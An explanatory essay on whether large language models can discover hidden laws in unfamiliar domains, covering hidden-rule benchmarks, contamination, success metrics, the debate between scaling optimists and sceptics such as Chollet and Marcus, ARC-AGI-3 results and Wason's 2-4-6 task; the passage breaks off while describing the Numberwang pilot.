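# Can large language models generate and test hypotheses in unfamiliar scientific domains, and what does that say about how close automated AI research is?

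## What it means to test whether a model can do science

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a great deal of established science. It is a separate question whether they can do science, which means finding out something that nobody has written down for them. Researchers study this by placing models in small artificial worlds, each with a hidden law, and asking them to find the law by experimenting. Much of the interest comes from the possibility that a model that can work out an unfamiliar setting by itself might also be able to do the research that leads to better models.

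### Models, agents and scaffolds

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of many simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train it to predict text from a huge number of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards useful or checkably correct answers. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Whatever a model retains of the law of gravity, for example, is spread across its connections, and nobody entered it as a rule, so an outsider has no simple way to look up what the model's training has already covered.

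On its own, an LLM only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text so that it can propose the next action. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes this work: the code, the prompts, the tools and any memory kept between steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a system an agent only if the LLM directs the process, and a workflow if a programmer has set the path in advance. The distinction matters here because if the scaffold fixes the order of the experiments, the programmer has done part of the science. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together, so a score never measures the model alone.

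### The cycle of inquiry

Suppose you observe that the Wi-Fi in a flat fails every evening around dinner. There are at least three possible explanations: the microwave oven interferes with the signal, the neighbours' networks crowd it out once everyone is home, or the provider's line is overloaded at that hour. Checking again at dinner tomorrow wouldn't help distinguish between them, since all three predict the same failure. Plugging a laptop into the router by cable is a much better test, because an overloaded line would slow the cabled laptop too, whereas the other two explanations predict that it will run normally.

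If it runs normally, the line is unlikely to be the cause, and the next experiment has to distinguish between the microwave and the neighbours. Running the microwave at noon, while the neighbours are out, would do that. If the Wi-Fi fails then, most people would stop testing and move the router.

To calculate what each step contributes, we start with equal confidence in the three explanations and assume that if an explanation is true, the result it predicts occurs nine times in ten. After each experiment, we multiply our confidence in each explanation by the probability of the observed result if that explanation were true, then rescale the three values so that they add up to 100%.

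| Explanation | At the start | Cabled laptop runs normally | Wi-Fi fails at noon with the microwave on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave oven | 33% | 47% | 89% |
| Neighbours' networks | 33% | 47% | 10% |
| Provider's line | 33% | 5% | 1% |

The repeat test at dinner would not have changed any number in the first column. Part of the skill is judging whether 89% is enough to stop, which depends on how serious a mistake would be and how many resources another experiment would take.

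In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, first published in 1890, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin recommended considering several explanations at once to guard against "parental affection" for a favourite theory. Sometimes more than one explanation is partly right. SERC, a science education centre at Carleton College, illustrates his method with the Great Lakes, which were probably shaped by a combination of stream erosion, glacial erosion and movements of the crust.

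Tests of LLMs turn this cycle into a procedure that a computer can run and score. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) formalizes it as a search for a hidden law f\*. The agent chooses an experiment x, the environment returns an outcome y that depends on x and f\*, and the agent may propose or revise a hypothesis between experiments. The agent has a fixed budget of experiments and aims to minimize the expected error between its final hypothesis and f\*. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) require the agent to state more of the cycle explicitly. At every turn, it must list at least two hypotheses with confidences that add up to one. Whenever it proposes an experiment, it must give the numerical result that each hypothesis predicts. The loop ends when confidence in the leading hypothesis passes a set threshold.

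Scoring only the final answer throws much of this away. An agent can run badly chosen experiments and then guess well, or run excellent ones and slip at the last step. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, therefore grade four steps separately:

- updating beliefs from the evidence so far
- identifying where the surviving hypotheses differ
- designing an experiment that exposes the difference
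- predicting what each hypothesis implies for that experiment

The agent has five rounds to find the true mechanism of a simulated chemical reaction. In each round, it picks starting concentrations and gets back noisy readings at six points in time, along with a measure of how well each of 20 candidate mechanisms fits all the data so far.

The agent has the 20 candidates from the start, so it never has to invent a hypothesis, which is arguably the hardest part of the cycle. Zhao and colleagues run their tasks both with and without candidate formulas.

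### Why examinations cannot settle the question

A model that correctly says the gravitational pull between two bodies falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles may have reasoned from the inverse-square law. It may also have recalled the answer from training, since many textbooks and web pages state it. The reply looks the same either way. Chamberlin drew a similar distinction between memorising the results of earlier investigators and trying to think independently, both of which an ordinary exam rewards.

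A prior is what a model expects before it sees any evidence from the task. Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or close variants of them, in the training data or in files the agent can read during the test, and it makes the test result unreliable. Priors are often useful and can save a chemist years of work. But a strong prior can also produce the right answer without any inquiry, and the examiner cannot tell when this has happened. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers do not currently track or disclose whether test questions were in their training data.

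One remedy is to measure how well the agent does from prior knowledge alone. Zhao and colleagues give each task under three conditions. In the first, the agent sees no data and must answer from the task description and what it already knows. In the second, it receives a preset batch of observations, and in the third, it chooses its own experiments. If the score without data is as high as the score with data, the observations contributed nothing. Comparing the scores for preset and self-chosen experiments gives a rougher indication of whether the agent chooses experiments well. They also draw some of their laws from papers published after the models' training data ends, which makes recall of those laws unlikely, though a closely related law may have been in print for decades.

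Exams also leave out most of the cycle. *Can LLMs play the game of science?*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, contrasts scientific work with puzzle tests that present fixed evidence and expect one answer. The test-taker never has to decide what to look at next, or whether the evidence is already good enough to commit to a theory.

### Three kinds of novelty

The test setting has to be new to the model, or the model could answer from memory. People mean quite different things by "new", and much of their disagreement about test results comes from this difference.

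The mildest form of unfamiliarity is a new instance of a known kind of rule. An examiner thinks of a rule about lists of whole numbers, for example that every number is a multiple of 3 or of 5 but never of 15, and the model proposes lists to find out which ones fit. This exact rule may never have been published, but similar number puzzles are common in books and on websites. *Numberwang*, a January 2025 post describing a small experiment of this kind, says that some or even all of its rules were probably in the training data. Failure on such a test is therefore more informative than success, because a model that succeeds may simply have remembered the rule.

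An altered law is a known scientific law that the examiner has deliberately changed so that remembering the original gives the wrong answer. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. If r² is changed to r³, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. An agent that can set the masses and distance and read off the force can discover this with two measurements, provided it thinks to check a law it has good reason to assume. *NewtonBench* (2026), by Zhao and colleagues, pairs each original physical law with an altered version and keeps the units consistent so that mismatched units don't reveal the change.

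Success here is hard to explain by recall, because recall would give the wrong answer. A model could fail either because it could not infer the new law or because it could not stop using the old one. Arithmetic offers a simple example of this conflict between a new rule and a familiar one. *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) cites earlier work that had models add numbers in base 9, where digits carry at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 7 + 5 is written 13, so a model that falls back on ordinary addition will wrongly answer 12.

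The most thorough option is to generate a world at random and describe it in invented words. *Numberwang* sketches a world of objects called zorples, which have a numerical property called zibblosity that might double whenever someone "splorficates" the zorple. No text about zorples existed before the test, so a model has no specific facts about them to recall. This is the clearest case of a novel domain, a setting whose laws could not have been in the training data. Parts of it are still familiar, including doubling and the idea that acting on an object changes one of its properties.

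Tests set in invented worlds are less like real science. Working scientists rely on background knowledge all the time, and an invented world removes most of it, along with the need to judge when to trust it. *NewtonBench* describes a three-way trade-off between scientific relevance, the ease of producing many tasks, and resistance to memorisation. No single kind of test achieves all three, which is a reason to look at several.

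### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An LLM usually picks its words partly by chance, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently. The two standard ways to summarise repeated runs can give very different impressions of the same agent.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to measure how well models write short programs. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to get the same request right every time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. Over three independent attempts, the chance that all succeed (pass^3) is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@3) is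 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The gap between the two grows with more attempts.

In practice nobody knows the true success rate and has to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The formula for pass^k gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The one for pass@k subtracts from one the share in which every run failed. Researchers then average over all the tasks in the test.

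Chen and colleagues observe that pass@k amounts to taking the best of k answers, as chosen by an oracle who can already check them. In an artificial world, the examiner is that oracle because they wrote the law. A researcher facing a real unknown has k candidate theories but no oracle, and can only choose between them by doing more experiments. A high pass@k is therefore most useful in fields where answers are easy to check.

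### Why the answer matters

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing questions to interpreting results, with little or no human direction. New research is by definition unfamiliar, and the post series *General Reasoning in LLMs* argues that the ability of LLMs to speed up AI research depends substantially on whether they can reason in novel domains as people do. According to *Numberwang*, if they cannot, one scientist might still direct a handful of models and work a few times faster, but probably could not have a thousand of them work on a problem unsupervised. If they can, better models could help build still better ones, a feedback loop that Bengio and colleagues list among the possible causes of accelerating progress. Faster progress would leave less time to develop safety methods and write laws. Few people work on AI safety, and what they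 should do first depends on whether they have a couple of years or a couple of decades.

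## The two main views, and one between them

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that AI would reach human level if developers kept scaling LLMs (training larger networks on more data with more computing power). He found it "strikingly plausible" that models would be doing the work of an AI researcher by 2027. François Chollet, who created a widely used software library for building neural networks, thought that LLMs would never do that work, however large they grew. He and Mike Knoop had just offered $500,000 for beating a set of visual puzzles that LLMs did badly on. Later that month, eggsyntax (2024) compared the two positions in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* and asked what evidence would decide between them.

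### The case that current architectures suffice

At the time eggsyntax, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, was undecided. He defines general reasoning as careful, step-by-step thinking that also works in novel situations. His argument about it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI research consists largely of new problems, so a system that does it unaided needs general reasoning.
2. LLMs seem to reason well about most things people ask them, yet in early 2024 they failed badly at certain planning problems and puzzles that people find fairly easy.
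3. A general reasoner should not fail at those, so the successes may be small extensions of examples in an enormous training set.
4. If that is so, and neither scaling nor scaffolding makes up for it, developers still need at least one major breakthrough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), and forecasts of its early arrival lose much of their support.
5. If there is no such limit, Aschenbrenner's forecast becomes much more credible.

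The conclusion therefore depends on whether the limit is real, whether scaling will remove it, and whether scaffolds can work around it.

The evidence for a real limit came mainly from Blocksworld, a planning problem in which blocks stand in stacks and the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement into another. Researchers made a disguised version by swapping the ordinary words for unrelated ones, so that one object might "feast" another. The rules stay the same, so a solver that relied only on them should do about equally well on both versions. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam et al., 2024) reports results for a range of earlier LLMs. Without a worked example, the best of them solved 62.6% of 600 ordinary puzzles and 0.8% of the disguised ones. With one worked example, none solved more than 4.3% of the disguised puzzles.

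A gap that large suggests the models had learned a lot about stacking blocks and little about planning. But some of the drop may come from the bizarre wording. As eggsyntax pointed out, the disguises use words in ways that conflict with normal English, and a version with random strings of letters would be nearly incomprehensible to people too.

The opposing view drew on everyday experience with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose reasoning was seldom plainly wrong. Sceptics also had a poor record of predicting what LLMs couldn't do. As late as 2020, some had argued that no pure LLM would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Theorists had also proved that the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, can in principle carry out general reasoning if it writes out intermediate steps, but the proof doesn't show that training on text produces this ability.

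Whether scaling would help depends on why the models fail. AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken attribute the failures to poor reliability. With a 5% chance of error at each step, a model completes a 15-step task about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Cutting the error rate to 1% raises that to 86%, so a modest improvement per step can look like a new ability. The disguised puzzles fit this account poorly. If a typical solution took 15 steps, the best scores without a worked example would correspond to an error rate of about 3% per step on ordinary puzzles and 27% on disguised ones, although only the vocabulary differs.

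Scaffolds had a mixed record. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, had got very good results on Chollet's puzzles by combining GPT-4o with a Python interpreter, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two general-purpose agents that had raised high hopes a year earlier, had disappointed.

Within a few months most of the sceptical evidence was out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocksworld puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The second result changed his view most, because earlier LLMs had failed almost entirely on the disguised puzzles. It also came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which had long doubted that LLMs could plan. On Chollet's puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. A study of scheduling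 that eggsyntax had also relied on turned out to be full of errors.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, because o1-preview spent far more computation on each answer than its predecessors. That mattered little to eggsyntax, who wanted to know whether LLMs could reason this way at all. Companies will pay for a lot of computation if the answer is valuable enough. But if o1-preview had worked from the rules alone, disguising the puzzles should have had very little effect, and instead it made the model fail nearly half of them.

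He revised his odds as follows. ARC is the name of Chollet's puzzle set, and 85% was the score needed for the grand prize.

| Prediction by eggsyntax | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| LLMs alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation, with tools and a simple scaffold, reaches 85% | 60% | 75% |
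| The generation after that does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with scaffolding, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

The last row matters most here, and he trusted it least. In June he wrote that he would not bet on either side of 65%.

In the introduction to his series *General Reasoning in LLMs*, he later wrote that the question had been answered to his satisfaction, and that he saw no fundamental architectural limit that would keep LLMs from scaling to AGI. He ends by giving an 85% chance that LLMs will come to contribute meaningfully to AI research, and an 80% chance that they will reach AGI, which he defines as doing the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of humans. Both figures assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power. He expects the models' unreliability to fade, citing a trend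 measured by the evaluator METR.

Neither figure is the probability that AI will run research by itself. Most people cannot do AI research, so a system could meet this definition of AGI without being able to do it. A model that writes code for a human team arguably already contributes meaningfully. The November 2024 estimate for original AI research comes closer to measuring that probability, though it leaves open how much human direction the work may involve.

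Much of his confidence comes from his observation, looking back after 18 months, that when sceptics name a specific missing capability, the next generation of models usually has it. By then, for example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 85% on the original ARC puzzles.

### The case that something is missing

Sceptics can be wrong about every specific task they say large language models cannot do and still have a point, because a completely general method may need too much computation to achieve what its backers want. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* (2024) illustrates this with an imaginary industry built on software that sorts lists by insertion, taking each item in turn and slotting it into place. Sceptics keep naming a list that they think is too long to sort, and they keep being wrong, because insertion works on lists of any length. However, it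 needs on the order of N² steps for N items, while better methods need about N log N. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against roughly 20 million.

The strong form of scepticism about LLMs is that they only memorise, and the weaker form is that they memorise too much. A single success on a truly new problem refutes the strong form. The weaker form could still be true however many tests LLMs solve, because it concerns how much data and computation they need for each new ability.

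The "stochastic parrot" view, that an LLM draws fairly shallow statistical inferences from its training text, belongs to the strong form. The writer Ted Chiang called the result "a blurry JPEG of the web". eggsyntax considers this view obviously false by now, because models trained only on text build internal maps of the globe and of game boards.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by the British research funding agency ARIA, reports a more careful argument from a debate the agency often has with others. The argument is that a model learns a probability distribution from its training data, so it may only be able to find simple derivations of rules it has already seen. If so, connecting it to more instruments would produce no new knowledge.

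Much of this view depends on the word "simple". In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dated from 1859. The proof follows from axioms already in the training data, but nobody would call it a simple derivation. A sceptic can still reply that mathematics is a special case, because laws of nature have to be discovered by experiment and can't be derived from anything written down. ARIA built invented worlds to test this. The agency also says it is unsure whether a related criticism, that models cannot come up with ideas "against the canon", stands up to scrutiny.

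Chollet's argument is closer to the weaker form. *ARC-AGI Series*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, explains that since 2019 he has defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill on unknown tasks. Suppose two people speak equally good Portuguese, one after six months of lessons and the other after twenty years in Lisbon. Their skill is the same, but the first has shown more of what Chollet calls intelligence. By this standard, we can learn little from a high exam score unless we know how much practice went into it, and LLMs have trained on a large part of everything people have written. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his complaint that pursuing ever-larger models blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence.

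In a January 2025 comment reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet conceded that passing his original puzzle test demonstrates "non-zero fluid intelligence", though it gives little indication of how much. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. Later that year, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) told a conference workshop that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is only the first stage of training, so this claim allows for progress by other means, including the kind of training that taught o1-preview to reason at length.

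### The test that was supposed to show the gap

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, so the games are similar to the artificial worlds that researchers use to test scientific inquiry. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. People with no prior training solved all the games, and every leading model scored below 1%.

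Chollet's explanation, in the Fast Company Middle East interview *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, was that models are "reliant on memorization and retrieval". He said they know more than any person but are very bad at recombining their knowledge on the spot to make sense of something new. He said they would need world modelling, which means building up a picture of what causes what, and continual learning, which means picking up a concept on one level, reusing it on the next while learning another, and so on. An LLM's connections normally stay fixed once training ends, so it can keep what it learns during a game only in its notes or in the text it can still see.

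An analysis of 160 runs two months later seemed to support him. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and played it that way. In another game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these findings to work out that it should align the container before pouring.

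Scores then rose very quickly. The table lists results from 2026. ARC Prize's standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The developer's settings also preserve the model's reasoning between steps and condense older material.

| Month | Model | Standard scaffold | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
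| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. For September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. This is more or less the world modelling that Chollet had said was missing.

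Chollet explained before the September result how he would interpret a very high score, so ARC Prize is not moving the goalposts when it denies that a perfect score proves AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* cites his view that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. He also told Fast Company Middle East that even a near-perfect score would not amount to human level, because the games take minutes to learn and a person keeps learning for decades. After the September result, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisers emphasised that the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. Chollet's diagnosis of the models' earlier failure has held up poorly. In March he attributed it to "the way the entire paradigm works", but six months later a commercial model had largely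 overcome it.

The two score columns also show that GPT-5.6 Sol improved almost fivefold when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which suggests that forgetting had held it back more than an inability to infer rules. A scaffold can therefore temporarily substitute for continual learning. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings of this kind as fair but rejects scaffolds built for the test. An experiment with Duke University, described by The Decoder, shows why. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the person who wrote the scaffold had already discovered how the familiar game worked.

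Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit rules and facts that a program can manipulate. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra a genuine advance and its use of symbolic world models "extraordinarily vindicating". He considered its robustness the key open question and expected it to perform best in domains where answers are easy to check, with many problems in open-ended real-world tasks. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that three days later he estimated Astra might meet one or two of the ten AGI criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

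Both camps can cite Astra as support. Those who trust scaling can say that a descendant of GPT-4 gained the missing ability when they expected, while Marcus can say that it succeeded by doing what he had long recommended. As he notes, outsiders know little about how the system works, so it is hard to tell whether the symbolic models emerged from ordinary training or OpenAI added something new.

Nicky Case, who wrote *Numberwang* with eggsyntax, has since argued for deliberately adding more symbolic reasoning. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules that explain the data. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's original set, for $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network,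 it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, so the stronger arguments for the symbolic program are that it is cheap to run and that a person can read every step of its reasoning.

Part of the remaining dispute is over the definition of AGI. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model that needed a thousand times more practice than a person would fail this definition but could still satisfy the one eggsyntax uses, which doesn't mention efficiency. Efficiency matters for automated research when there are few examples to learn from, as with a newly discovered phenomenon.

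### Why a larger agent might still not be a scientist

The most detailed recent argument against autonomy is *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It argues that the way developers train and deploy LLM agents leaves out things that discovery in the natural sciences requires, and that more scale and better scaffolds will not supply them.

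People choose the research problem before any agent starts work. AI tools favour questions with plenty of data and a number to optimise. In research on solid battery electrolytes, for instance, a model can propose materials that conduct ions well, but a human has to judge whether low conductivity or difficult manufacture is currently limiting progress.

Models also lack knowledge that never gets published. Journals publish conclusions and successes, so a model trained on papers doesn't learn which reagents are unreliable or which approaches several groups tried and abandoned. Records of failures can be valuable. In a 2016 study, a machine learning model trained partly on unpublished failed reactions predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

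They also argue that models lean towards consensus. After pretraining, developers adjust a model to give answers that human raters prefer, which narrows the range of its answers. The researchers gave 12 models from four developers about 100 papers in materials science and biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two answers from the same model scored 0.72 on average for the materials papers, and answers from different developers' models scored 0.64. Ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Using ten different models raised this only to 3.6 and 3.1.

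So consulting several models adds little variety. But these numbers compare models only with one another, and ten scientists who had all read the same paper might also converge. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause either, because the models also share much of their pretraining data.

Finally, most scientific tests of AI reward a single correct prediction, and current agents have no good way to feed the results of physical experiments back into the models that made the prediction. Bisht and colleagues think scaffolds don't help much with any of these problems, because searching the literature cannot find what nobody wrote down, and a second agent that criticises the first can only reorder the first agent's ideas.

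In one of their examples, Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern in 1982 that crystallographers considered impossible, and 29 years later he received a Nobel Prize for it. They suggest that a statistical model would probably have rejected the observation because it contradicted its training data. But human experts did much the same for several years, so the example doesn't clearly separate models from people.

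Their remedies also bring them closer to eggsyntax's view than their paper's title suggests. They propose training models on scientific simulators, collecting records of failed hypotheses, changing the last stage of training to preserve variety, and giving agents a lasting record of claims with a level of confidence in each. Developers could try all of these on systems built around LLMs. They also exempt mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within seconds, because the difficulties grow with how hard it is to find out that one is wrong. AI research probably falls between mathematics and the fields where checking is hardest. Its experiments run on computers and leave complete logs, even of failures, but a large training run takes weeks and people can disagree about what the result means.

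### Useful under direction, unable to run alone

Bisht and colleagues accept that AI already works as a "co-scientist", performing one or more steps of research while people keep at least one of the others, such as specifying the problem or interpreting the results. They count the most famous successes in this category, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists had formally stated that problem fifty years before AlphaFold solved it, and they had an agreed way to check the answers. Bisht and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which people and AI working together produced the best scientific output, and quality declined under full automation.

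How much such an assistant speeds up research depends on the work it leaves to people. A reader replying to *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* estimated that a model that wrote all of a top researcher's code ten times faster would speed up progress by 50% at most, because thinking up ideas and waiting for training runs would take as long as before. If coding takes a share s of the time, the overall speed-up is 1 / (1 − s + s/10), which is 1.5 when s is about 37%. With that share, even infinitely fast coding would raise the overall speed-up to only about 1.6.

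Another reader questioned whether research needs full generality. This reader argued that people rarely reason far outside their experience either. They learn abstract concepts, usually from other people, that turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. A person comes up with a truly new concept perhaps a few times in a lifetime, and humanity took a very long time to arrive at Newton's physics even though the data were available. People are better than LLMs at testing their clumsy guesses against evidence, but a scaffold might be able to add that. If it can't, the model could ask a human for help with the few truly new problems. Solving the other 99% might make research nearly 100 times faster.

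This is a good objection to the assumption that only a fully general reasoner could transform research. The estimate of 100 times is much weaker, because it depends on all problems taking the same amount of time. If the new problems are 1% of the total but take 30% of a researcher's time, the speed-up cannot exceed about 3.3 times, however fast the model handles the rest. It is also far from obvious that a scaffold can easily give a model the habit of testing its guesses, which is the skill that experiments with hidden laws are designed to measure.

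Bisht and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with science as a whole, not with individual scientists, who they agree are biased and often wrong. In science as a whole, rivals try to replicate each other's results and reviewers look for mistakes. If different models tend to produce the same ideas, asking a second model provides less of this correction than asking a second scientist.

The middle position may not be stable. According to one reply to *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, the scaling view is more modest than its critics think, because it only requires LLMs to become good enough to help fix their own remaining flaws. On this view, human-directed research is temporary because it helps produce LLMs that no longer need human direction. The co-scientist camp would expect people to withdraw only from the parts of research where someone has solved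 the underlying problem.

### Where the views part

Few of the people quoted here still claim that LLMs only parrot their training data, or that present models can run a research programme without supervision. What they disagree about comes down to questions that experiments can at least partly answer:

- When a model meets an unfamiliar system, does it work out the rules, or does it treat the system as something it has read about?
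- How many observations does it need to learn a new rule, compared with a person?
- Are its failures occasional slips that further training will reduce, or is there a step it cannot perform at all?
- Does it abandon a favoured hypothesis when the evidence turns against it?
- How much of a success belongs to the scaffold, and would the same scaffold work in a setting its designers had never seen?
- Does skill at finding a hidden law carry over to research in which nobody has chosen the question or knows the answer?
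- How much of a researcher's time goes into the parts that models cannot yet do?

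## Games in which a model must find a hidden rule

Many of the hidden-rule games that researchers now give to LLMs descend from one psychology experiment on people. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set fitted the rule. They announced the rule once they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

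The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students guessed a more specific rule, usually that the numbers go up in twos, and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. Every answer was yes, so they became sure of a rule that was wrong. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule, after an average of eight tests. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had run fewer than four. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which later adapted the task for LLMs, reports that 21 of the 29 students had found the rule by the end.

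Some students found it hard to give up an idea even after Wason had rejected it. One announced that the middle number was the average of the outer two. When that failed, she tried three more sets and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule in different words. Psychologists came to use the term confirmation bias for the general tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

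### When a positive test is the right one

The students' way of reasoning would not hurt them everywhere, despite what that name suggests. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that its effect depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. A positive test tries a case that should fit the rule if your hypothesis is right, and a negative test tries one that should not. Suppose your hypothesis is "numbers increasing by two". The table shows what you would learn from one test of each kind if the true rule were something else.

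| True rule | Positive test: 1, 3, 5 | Negative test: 4, 6, 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | Fits, as you predicted | Fits, so your hypothesis is wrong |
| Three even numbers | Doesn't fit, so your hypothesis is wrong | Fits, so your hypothesis is wrong |
| Consecutive even numbers | Doesn't fit, so your hypothesis is wrong | Doesn't fit, as you predicted |

The top row shows Wason's task, where the hypothesis (numbers that increase by two) is narrower than the rule (numbers that increase). Every sequence that fits the hypothesis also fits the rule, so no positive test can expose the mistake. In the bottom row the hypothesis is too broad, and only positive tests can expose the mistake, because every negative test gets a "no", as the hypothesis predicts.

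In real life you don't know which row you are in, but you may know roughly how common the thing you are studying is. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a risk profile also covers 1% of people and is half right. Half the people who match the profile will be healthy, and each of them shows that the profile is wrong. Among people who don't match it, only about one in 200 will be sick. More generally, if the target and the hypothesis each cover a share p of all cases, testing a case that fits the hypothesis is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute it as testing one that doesn't. For p = 1% the ratio is 99. Most things that people investigate are uncommon, so positive testing is usually sensible. It failed Wason's students because he deliberately chose a rule that included everything the obvious guesses covered, and more.

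Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish testing cases that your hypothesis excludes from testing cases that are most likely to prove it wrong. Only the second is good advice in general. Researchers who study LLMs often measure the first but describe it as the second.

### Ten rules and eleven models

*Numberwang*, the January 2025 pilot by eggsyntax and Nicky Case, extended Wason's design from one rule to ten. They wrote 60 rules about lists of whole numbers and sampled ten across the range of difficulty. The easiest was Wason's own rule, and the hardest required each number to be the first non-zero digit of the result of dividing the previous number by 17.

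Each of 11 models received three lists that fitted the rule. It could then propose five lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and learn which ones fitted. In every round it had to write down six hypotheses compatible with the evidence so far, and the prompt included explicit instructions to look for tests that could prove it wrong. It ended the game by giving one final answer. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, also one of the players, judged both the test lists and the final answers.

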